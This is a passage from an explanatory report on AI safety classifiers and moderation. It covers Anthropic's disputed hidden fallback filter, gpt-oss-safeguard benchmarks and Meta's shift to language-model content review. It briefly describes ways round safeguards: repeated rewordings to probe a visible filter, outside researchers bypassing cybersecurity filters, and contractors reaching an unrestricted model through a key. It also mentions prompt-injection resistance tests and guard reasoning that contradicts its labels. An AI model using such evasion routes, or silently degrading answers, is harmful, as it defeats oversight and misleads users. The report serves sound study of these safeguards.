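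Objections came within hours. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, calling it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen those who say AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier AI research while weakening it for everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, a former co-lead of Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed to people who develop AI for research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

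Anthropic changed the policy almost at once. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reprints a statement from that week in which the company promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in cybersecurity and biology. Developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

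Anthropic defended its original choice of a hidden filter by arguing that users can probe a visible one. Each visible block shows an attacker that a wording has failed, so he tries another. If every rewording has a 5% chance of getting through, 50 attempts give him a 92% chance of at least one success, and he knows which one it was. Building a visible filter that withstands this kind of search takes time. With a hidden filter, the attacker gets 50 answers and has to work out which are sound, which for AI development can mean running expensive experiments. The developer can therefore aim a hidden filter at a narrower set of requests, which let Anthropic release Fable 5 quickly with, it said, very few false positives.

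But a false positive does more damage when the user doesn't know about it. A researcher whose harmless request triggers a hidden filter gets a worse answer, has no particular reason to distrust it, and may base further work on it. She doesn't know that she needs to rephrase the question or try another model. She also can't report the mistake, so the developer doesn't get the complaints it would use to correct a visible filter, and outsiders have little means of checking that false positives are rare.

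A hidden filter also leads users to suspect interference in many answers it did not affect. Suppose ordinary errors spoil 5% of a model's answers and the filter spoils another 0.03%. Out of 10,000 answers, about 503 are bad, and users cannot tell which three of those the filter spoiled.

On balance the case against the hidden filter was stronger, partly because Anthropic had disclosed it, which lost some of the advantage of secrecy but left most of the harm. Anyone determined to get around the restriction could read the system card and learn to test the answers, whereas most ordinary users would never open a 319-page document. Making the fallback visible did not satisfy critics like Howard, who opposed the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

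### More blocked coding, fewer blocked biology questions

After outside researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity filters in June, Anthropic trained an improved classifier before restoring access to the model on 1 July. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, but even a small increase would affect many people, because programming is one of the model's main strengths.

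For biology, by contrast, Anthropic loosened the filter. On 7 August it announced a new biology classifier that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples, as with the earlier Constitutional Classifiers. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and could do more for doctors and nurses. Since almost every biology question had fallen back before, the reduction implies that roughly one in seven still did. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to go to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that this still made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research or drug development.

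A drop in fallbacks can come from a better classifier or just from a higher threshold. In the earlier example, a threshold of 1 blocks 159,000 harmless requests and misses two harmful ones. A threshold of 2 blocks 86% fewer harmless requests, or 23,000, but misses 16 harmful ones. If retraining then raised the average score of the harmful requests from 3 to 4, a threshold of 2 would still block 23,000 harmless requests but miss only two harmful ones.

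Anthropic says its classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could be used for good or harm. It also checked that the classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research. This suggests that most of the improvement was real, and a constitution with more detailed exceptions is a plausible cause. But the announcement doesn't give miss rates from before and after the change, so readers can't tell whether the classifier also lets more harmful requests through.

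By launching Fable 5 before the better classifier was ready, Anthropic gave users in other fields about 40 more days of access than if it had waited until August. The classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, but the US government's order made the model unavailable for 19 of those days.

### The filters by the time of Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists adjusted safety interventions among the changes. By the time Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, Anthropic had extended much of the filter design to its cheaper Opus models. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic's help page for users of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, explains how the filters work on those models and how they compare with the Fable filters.

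Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's, and in both cases the fallback is Opus 5. It also has classifiers for frontier AI development similar to those on the Fable models, so the restriction that caused the dispute in June remains in visible form. The restriction covers a small set of tasks, such as writing low-level code for certain AI chips, and Anthropic says the vast majority of ordinary AI research should not trigger it. Cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 and 5.5 fall back to Opus 4.8. The system blocks attempts at distillation, such as asking the model to repeat its private reasoning word for word, without falling back to another model.

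Some features of this system can make a false positive more troublesome. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. After a switch, the weaker model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If they do, the original request may trigger the filter again because it is still part of the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation.

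Anthropic charges for requests about biology, distillation and frontier AI development even if it blocks them before the model has written anything. It does this to make systematic attacks on the filters more expensive, and says these categories have the lowest false positive rates. Cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage are free, which implies that the cybersecurity filters had a higher false positive rate as of September 2026.

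Anthropic has also begun to take account of who is asking. Its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program give approved users less restrictive filters, and it is building signs of an account's trustworthiness into its safeguards. This can reduce false positives even if the filters get no better at classifying text, because the base rate of harmful requests differs between groups of users. Suppose the wording of a request is 20 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If one in 10,000 requests from the general public is harmful, a request with that wording has about a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful. If the rate among verified laboratories is one in a million, the chance is about 1 in 50,000, and a filter that blocks the request from the public may allow it from a laboratory. The programs depend on checking applicants properly, since a malicious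 person who gets approval also gets the weaker filter.

### Traffic that no classifier checked

A classifier's safety margin has no effect on traffic that bypasses the classifier. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, about 133 million exchanges on the company's platforms for human feedback did so during an eleven-month gap that ended in April 2026. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the same figure and says the disclosure is in section 4.5.8.2.2 of the company's report.

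That is an average of about 2,660 exchanges for each of the roughly 50,000 contractors, far more than the dozens of questions that Anthropic thinks a non-expert would need to make a biological weapon. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating fixed answers. Many of the outside vendors that vetted them could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for. The company conceded in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer. Anthropic's later review of the transcripts is fairly reassuring about actual misuse, though it relied on one model to choose which conversations people read.

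thezvi also describes a smaller incident from the same report, in which a few contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, and could talk to it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. In his view, someone who claims to have got past the classifiers may well have found a route that avoids them, with no need for a jailbreak.

### The pause of November 2026

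In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches. Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, attributes that delay to work on security and alignment.

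In June Anthropic had faced much the same problem and chosen to release the model with a very wide margin. The threshold formula suggests why that may no longer have been enough. A more capable model can do more harm, which raises H and lowers the probability at which blocking is justified, so the same classifier has to block more harmless requests. Anthropic could block nearly all of biology in June because most customers wanted Fable 5 for something else. It could hardly do the same with programming, which accounts for much of the demand and in which harmless work overlaps with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Reducing misses without blocking the work that customers pay for would then require a better classifier.

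Amodei said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and Nolan reports that the company was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

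## gpt-oss-safeguard, a moderation model that reads the rules it applies

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released two moderation models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whose weights anyone may download and modify. The models read the rules each time they run, so they do not need retraining when the rules change. By contrast, when Anthropic loosened the biology filter on Fable 5, its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution and then retrained the classifier on new examples.

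### Learning rules from examples, or reading them

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual way to build a moderation classifier. People label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a content policy, and the classifier learns to reproduce the labels. It never receives the policy, so it has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common.

Most guard models, classifiers that developers can download and run alongside their own chatbots, work this way. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard sort text into fixed categories such as violence and self-harm. These categories would be little help to a gaming forum that wants to label posts about cheating, one of OpenAI's examples.

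gpt-oss-safeguard takes two inputs, a content policy and the text to classify. The text can be a user's message, a chatbot's reply or a whole conversation. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a label, and the developer decides what to do with the label. This makes it a judge with extra training for moderation. The larger version has 117 billion parameters, of which it uses 5.1 billion at a time, and developers can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

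### Safety Reasoner

The open models are based on Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI built for its own products. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, giving it a content policy and a text to label, and rewarding labels that matched the judgement of human experts. For gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to reason from a supplied policy in the same way.

In image generation and in the video generator Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step as the system produces them and can block them in real time. For biology and self-harm, it is the second stage of a cascade like Anthropic's, and sorts text on these subjects into detailed categories that determine how the system responds. OpenAI lists GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent among the systems Safety Reasoner protects.

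OpenAI often launches a new model with strict rules and relaxes them as it learns how people use the model, which is easier when changing the rules doesn't require retraining. But safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some launches, adding about 19% to the compute used for everything else. Anthropic's probe-based system adds about 1%, but it covers a much narrower subject.

### Changing one line of a content policy

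Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot under this content policy:

1. A reply violates the policy if it states how much of a named medicine to take.
2. A reply is allowed if it explains what a medicine does without giving a dose.
3. A reply is allowed if it refers the user to a pharmacist without giving a dose.

A user asks a chatbot about a headache. The chatbot replies that adults can take 400 mg of ibuprofen up to three times a day, and should see a pharmacist if the pain lasts. The advice is ordinary and ends with a referral, but it includes a dose, so rule 1 applies, rule 3 does not, and the correct label is "violates".

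The pharmacy then decides that this is too strict and adds a line:

4. Rule 1 does not apply to doses printed on the packet of a medicine sold without a prescription.

The same reply should now be labeled "allowed". The new rule takes effect with the next reply the model checks, with no change to the model's weights. With a conventional classifier, the pharmacy would have to find the training examples that mention such doses, relabel them, retrain the classifier and test it again.

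A weakness of the new line is that the model has to know what is printed on the packet. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model gave wrong answers to 82% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. The dose of ibuprofen is much better known than most facts in such tests, but listing the permitted doses in the policy would still be safer.

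Real policies are longer, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* prints one for gpt-oss-safeguard with definitions, criteria and labelled examples. The policy also tells the model never to follow instructions inside the text under review, since someone could write "label this as safe" in a post. OpenAI tested a related weakness in chat, where a user tried to make the model say "access granted" against its standing instructions. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both less often than the gpt-oss models they came from.

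### OpenAI's results

OpenAI compared the models on three tests. The first is internal and uses several content policies at once. In the second, the models applied OpenAI's internal policies to a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022. In the third, they applied a short hand-written policy to ToxicChat, a dataset of messages that people sent to an open-source chatbot.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
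|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of violating items that the model flags, or 1 minus the miss rate.

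F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a test contains 100 violating items and a model flags 90 items, 75 of them correctly, its precision is 83%, its recall 75% and its F1 79%. F1 also depends on how common violations are in the test. A model with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% has an F1 of 88% if half the items are violations, but only 77% if 7% are, which is roughly the share in ToxicChat. F1 scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable.

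The multi-policy scores are much lower because OpenAI counts a success only if the model gives the right label under every policy supplied with a text. A model that is right 92.6% of the time on each policy, with independent errors, would get all of a hypothetical ten policies right only 46% of the time.

The extra training raised the larger model's score by 13.8 points on the internal test but by only about 2.5 points on each public one, perhaps because the internal test is closer to the training tasks. GPT-5 thinking outscored both open models on ToxicChat. ToxicChat's labels come from its own annotators, so a model can apply OpenAI's short policy correctly and still lose points. *CourtGuard* (2026) documents this problem across safety benchmarks, each with its own definition of harm. Some labels flipped when the researchers applied a different policy.

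### When a trained classifier is the better choice

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It also says that reasoning takes so much time and compute that it is hard to apply to all the content on a large platform. OpenAI reduces this load by using small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner checks. In some cases it also lets a reply go ahead while the check is running, and intervenes if the check finds a problem.

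Independent work supports both points for familiar kinds of harm. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 5,000 sets of prompts, reasoning and replies, labelled mostly by a majority vote of three language models. On prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 87.0%, compared with 85.5% for a version of Qwen3Guard with only 0.6 billion parameters. The two were level on final replies. The larger model clearly led only on the reasoning that chatbots write before they answer, with 79.6% against 71.8%.

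To isolate the effect of reasoning, Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same small Llama model twice on about 127,000 examples, once with written reasoning and once with labels alone. The average F1 was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. A different classifier with 395 million parameters, also trained on labels alone, reached 82.9% with about a hundredth of the compute that a reasoning guard needs.

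The difference was larger at a threshold strict enough to hold the false positive rate at 1%. The small classifier then caught 44.8% of harmful items, while a reasoning guard called GuardReasoner caught 10.1%. Na attributes this to GuardReasoner's confidence, which is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold does little to separate clear cases from doubtful ones. These experiments used fixed categories and did not include gpt-oss-safeguard. Na expects reasoning to be more useful for policies that require combining rules in several steps.

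### Tests with changed rules

Guard models with fixed categories do badly when the rules change, even if they receive the new rules. *SafePro* (2026) tested guard models on unsafe professional tasks for AI agents. With a policy written for the test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reads the rules it applies, detected 50.5% of the unsafe tasks, while Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, detected 10.9%.

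*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested moderation models on records of agents' actions under rules that varied from case to case. Sending a document, for example, might be allowed under one policy and forbidden under another. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught only 26% of violations because it kept applying its own categories. The same model learned to follow the supplied policy after further training on records whose labels changed with the policy, with rewards for naming exactly the rules an agent had broken. It then caught 82% of violations and judged 89.5% of all cases correctly, up from 58.9%.

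Part of this gain comes from training on the same kind of data as the test. *DynaGuard* (2025) introduced another guard for user-defined rules and a separate test, DynaBench. On DynaBench, AdaGuard was right 76.8% of the time, compared with 80.1% for DynaGuard's own 8-billion-parameter model and 83.1% for the general model GPT-5.2.

A guard that ignores the policy can still get 50% on ordinary accuracy if every item appears under two policies that require opposite labels. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test for image moderation, therefore includes a score that counts an item as correct only if the guard labels it correctly under both policies, so a guard that ignores the policy would score zero.

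The most demanding test of gpt-oss-safeguard is *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which pairs 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty. Each model has to list every rule that the conversation breaks. The easiest policies have about 16 independent rules. The next level has about 29, including conditions that tighten other rules and exceptions that cancel them. The hardest policies express similar structures in invented terms, so models cannot rely on prior knowledge of safety. The table shows how often each model named exactly the right set of rules.

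| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

The longer policies explain only part of the fall from 38.6% to 2.0%. If errors are independent, a score of 38.6% on 16 rules corresponds to about 94% accuracy per rule, and the same accuracy on 29 rules would give about 18%. The rest of the fall must come from interactions between the rules. The model often applied an exception because one phrase in the conversation resembled its condition, even though the context showed that the exception didn't apply.

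This matters for the pharmacy because its one-line change was an exception. The model could probably handle four rules, but a company that adds exceptions for years could end up with a policy that the model applies badly. Checking one rule at a time restores most of the accuracy, but it requires a separate run for every rule and someone to work out which exceptions belong to which rule, as Zhang and colleagues did for this part of the test. Language models wrote the conversations, policies and labels, and human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked, so even a perfect model might not score 100%.

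### Long texts and conversations

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tests whether guard models still detect short harmful passages hidden in harmless Wikipedia text. The table gives the share of harmful inputs that five of the models flagged at two lengths. Qwen3Guard has an intermediate "controversial" label, which counts as a flag in the strict setting.

| Model | 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
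| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 66.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 55.5% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 86.4% | 0.1% |

Harmless filler lowered recall more than length itself did. Average recall fell from 76% to 25% when the researchers padded the harmful passage with Wikipedia text, but only from 85% to 68% when they padded it with copies of itself. In the six models they examined internally, the part of the computation that produces the label gave the harmful passage three to five times less weight in the longest texts.

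One remedy is to split a long text into pieces and check each separately, which raised average performance considerably. But each piece adds another chance of a false positive, and splitting can separate parts of a conversation that are harmful only together.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) examined conversations in which risk builds up over several turns. It measured how often a guard scores a risky conversation higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On conversations written by people, the smallest Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695. Qwen3Guard can thus be very good at detecting risk that builds up over a conversation and still miss a single harmful passage in a very long text.

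### Harmless text that guard models flag

Researchers test for unneeded refusals with harmless prompts that contain alarming words. In one test, reported in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the prompts contain one to three words typical of attempts to hijack a chatbot. Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the prompts with one trigger word. With three, they flagged 3.5%, 0.9% and 2.7% respectively, while IBM's Granite guard flagged 10.6%. Google's ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts, but in the tests by Chen and colleagues it missed more than half of the harmful inputs even when they were short. In those same tests, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b wrongly flagged 19% of the short harmless texts, many of which came from benchmarks with deliberately difficult cases.

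Ordinary traffic should be easier to classify. *PGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard that checks a chatbot's replies as they are written, reports that its versions blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries from real use, fewer than Qwen3Guard did. Even the lowest rate means blocking 37,000 of every million harmless queries. Anthropic's filter for weapons questions flagged a far smaller share of traffic, but a general guard has to cover many more subjects, including some where people disagree about what is harmful.

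Developers can also reduce such errors by writing down what is harmless in the policy they supply. The policy from Artificial Analysis allows any mention of a sensitive topic for education, news, fiction or prevention, and gives a question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history as an example.

### Does the written reasoning explain the label?

OpenAI says developers can use the reasoning to understand the model's decisions, but warns that it can contain invented content, including statements that do not reflect the policy the model was given. OpenAI did not train the reasoning text directly, because rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good could make the text a worse guide to how the model works. This does not guarantee that the label follows from the reasoning.

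In other guard models, the reasoning sometimes contradicts the label. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found models that described a harm in their reasoning and then labelled the text safe, or described a text as harmless and then labelled it unsafe. A moderator who read only the reasoning would misjudge what the system did in these cases. Wu and colleagues asked guard models to quote the passage that justified each label. Even the best model's quotations matched the reference passages poorly, with a word-level F1 of 12% to 15%.

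The reasoning can also agree with the label without having produced it. When Na had a reasoning guard write its reasoning several times for the same text, the majority label differed from the original in only 5% of cases. This is weak evidence, since sound reasoning would also lead to the same answer each time. Na found stronger evidence with a probe on the model's activations. The probe's confidence that a text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end, which suggests that the model had settled on a label before it wrote most of its explanation.

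The result may not apply to complicated policies. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high, its results on independent rules hardly changed, but a more lenient version of the matching score rose by 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and by 14.5 points on those with invented terms. The reasoning evidently helped determine the answer in those cases. The explanation may therefore be least informative for simple cases, where the model could have given the label without it.

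*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) proposes a guard whose explanations researchers can test. The guard generates an argument that a prompt is safe, then an argument that it is unsafe, and compares the two. If it classifies the prompt as unsafe, it lists the phrases responsible, and the researchers check whether the classification depends on those phrases.

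Developers can run a similar check on gpt-oss-safeguard by editing the policy. If the model allows the ibuprofen reply and cites rule 4, deleting rule 4 should change the label back to "violates". If the label stays the same, rule 4 was not the reason the model allowed the reply, even though the model cited it.

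## Meta's move to language models for content review in 2026

In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that language models would take over much of the work of deciding which posts and accounts break its rules. These models classify what people post. A person can lose a post or a whole account because of a false positive, which is more serious than a chatbot's filter wrongly blocking an answer.

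### What changed

Meta (2026) said in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would introduce the new systems over the next few years, each only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. The company had long combined automated detection with human reviewers, many of them employed by outside firms such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). It now planned to rely less on those firms. People would still write the rules, evaluate the models and handle the riskiest decisions, such as appeals from users who had lost their accounts.

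In May 2025, Meta was already saying that language models were starting to outperform people "for select policy areas" (WYSU, 2025). It was also using them to clear posts that it was highly confident broke no rules. By June 2026, language models handled about half of review requests, and Meta aimed for 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). The models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, but recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

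Human review shrank at the same time. Meta laid off 10% of its workforce in May, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that some of the people who left had judged accounts and appeals.

### Meta's figures and its employees' account

Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. In Meta's early results, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta also says the systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, while it previously covered about 80 languages.

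Employees gave the *Guardian* a different account in November. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their complaints that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that break no rules. They described "skeleton teams", some with only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and said that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. These employees are anonymous and have watched colleagues lose their jobs, so they may be inclined to see the worst, but they also see individual errors that don't show up in an average.

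Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language. A model lowers this to 8% in the languages that make up 90% of posts, but raises it to 15% in the rest. The overall error rate falls to 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%, which is 13% lower than before, but speakers of the smaller languages face 50% more errors.

Meta's figures can't settle the question, because the company didn't say which posts it sampled, which languages they were in, or who decided what counted as a mistake. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says only that the company compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". If Meta also treats those reviewers' decisions as the right answers, it will count any error they share with the model as a correct decision. Some shared errors are likely, since the models learn from reviewers' past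 decisions.

It's also unclear what "13% fewer mistakes" measures. If 100 of 1,000 removals are wrong, it could mean that the wrong share falls from 10% to 8.7%. With 10% more correct removals, or 990 instead of 900, wrongful removals would then fall only from 100 to about 94. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and the two other co-chairs of the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, welcomed the potential benefits but urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform across different cultures and conflict zones.

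Meta publishes what it calls enforcement precision, the share of its removals that are correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. The rise on Instagram fits Meta's claim that language models reduce mistakes, though Meta had also been changing its other automated systems and its rules. These figures are global averages, so they don't show whether the employees' complaint about languages other than English is justified.

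At Meta's scale, even a small error rate affects many people. Meta estimated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports from the company's figures that this came to over 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. That is about 570,000 a day across both platforms.

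Meta has also started using AI to estimate how common violations are on its platforms, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The company credits language models with reducing the share of Facebook views that contain nudity or sexual activity from about 0.10% to 0.08% or less. Such results could be harder to interpret if similar models remove posts and label the sample used for the estimate, because violations that both miss would not be counted.

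### How a lower error rate can silence more people

A classifier that makes fewer mistakes per post can still make more mistakes in total if it checks more posts. Suppose people review a million reported posts a month, wrongly remove 5% of the harmless ones and catch 80% of the violations. A language model wrongly removes 13% fewer of the harmless posts it checks and catches 10% more of the violations. Because the model is fast, the company also has it check four million posts that nobody reported, few of which break the rules.

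| | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Posts checked | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Violations among them | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Harmless posts wrongly removed | 5% | 4.35% |
| Violations caught | 80% | 88% |
| Correct removals | 160,000 | 352,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 40,000 | 200,100 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 20% | 36% |

The model has lower error rates than the human reviewers on both violating and harmless posts, yet wrongful removals increase fivefold. Its error rate on harmless posts is 13% lower, so wrongful removals increase if it checks over 15% more harmless posts than the reviewers did. The share of removals that are wrong also rises, because violations are less common among posts that nobody reported. The company may still think this worthwhile, since it also removes 192,000 more violating posts.

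Meta's published precision has not fallen as it does in this example. Since early 2025 the company has focused its automated searches on illegal content and severe violations, which should reduce wrongful removals. But Meta says the new systems can add capacity in any language as needed, so the number of posts they check could grow quickly.

### Banned accounts and appeals

Losing an account can harm someone far more than losing a post. Constantin retells several cases from a July 2026 *New York Times* investigation. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March Meta flagged their accounts for deletion under its fraud rules. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal in an automated reply and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group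 JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She recovered them only when the newspaper intervened.

Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts that the newspaper raised. If so, these cases are not evidence against the new language models, but they do show how important appeals are. Meta says people make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. That is hard to reconcile with a petition, signed by more than 60,000 users, which asks Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

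The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published in June, was its first decision on a permanent ban. The Board agreed with Meta's ban on an Instagram user who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. But it received more than 750 public comments, largely from people who did not understand their own bans or thought them wrong. Many said even their appeals seemed to have had no human oversight. People with grievances are the most likely to comment, so the comments are weak evidence of how common wrongful bans are. The Board called on platforms to tell users when automation played a part in a ban, let them explain their appeals in writing, and prioritize human review in borderline cases.

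In the same case, Meta did not promptly review the threats when the user posted them, and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. With fewer human reviewers, both victims and people who were wrongly banned could find it harder to get help this way.

Reversal rates can show that a particular rule or tool has gone wrong. The Oversight Board reported in a 2022 decision that 215 people had appealed against the automated removal of one cartoon and that 98% of them had won. A human reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of forbidden images, and software then removed every copy it found. Despite the successful appeals, Meta left the image in the bank until the Board took up the case. The 98% figure covers a single image and does not measure Meta's overall error rate. A language model can multiply mistakes in a similar way. If it misreads a slang expression, it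 may do so in thousands of posts, whereas thousands of human reviewers would not all make the same mistake.

Mistakes during elections drew particular attention in autumn 2026. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes on the day of its national protests. Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said its security systems had detected an automated tool reading profiles. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts, which Meta attributed to technical errors. To satisfy Brazil's electoral court, Meta promised that a person would check, within two hours, any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. None of Meta's explanations involves a language model misjudging a post, so these cases are better evidence about automation in general than about the new classifiers.

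The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate was about six times higher in 2026. Some of the increase may come from more people knowing where to report a takedown, and the group does not count takedowns by the new and old systems separately.

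### Errors by dialect and language

Moderation classifiers made uneven errors long before language models took over content review. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English correlated more strongly with hate speech labels than features of what they called White-aligned English. A classifier trained on such labels can learn to treat the dialect as a sign of hate. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, cites this finding as one of several ways classifiers penalise the people they should protect. Narrow training data add to the problem. In one hate speech dataset, a single author accounted for 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones, so a classifier could do well by learning that author's habits.

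Language models learn from much more varied text, but they also struggle when a word's meaning depends on who is speaking. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs that members of the targeted communities sometimes use with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community judged each post. None of the systems reliably matched these judgements, and all of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

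Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This changed the models' explanations more than their decisions, which is discouraging for anyone using classifiers such as gpt-oss-safeguard that read their rules from a prompt. The systems tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are older than the models Meta now uses. For some of the specialised systems, the researchers also counted any flag as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, although the system might have flagged the post for another reason.

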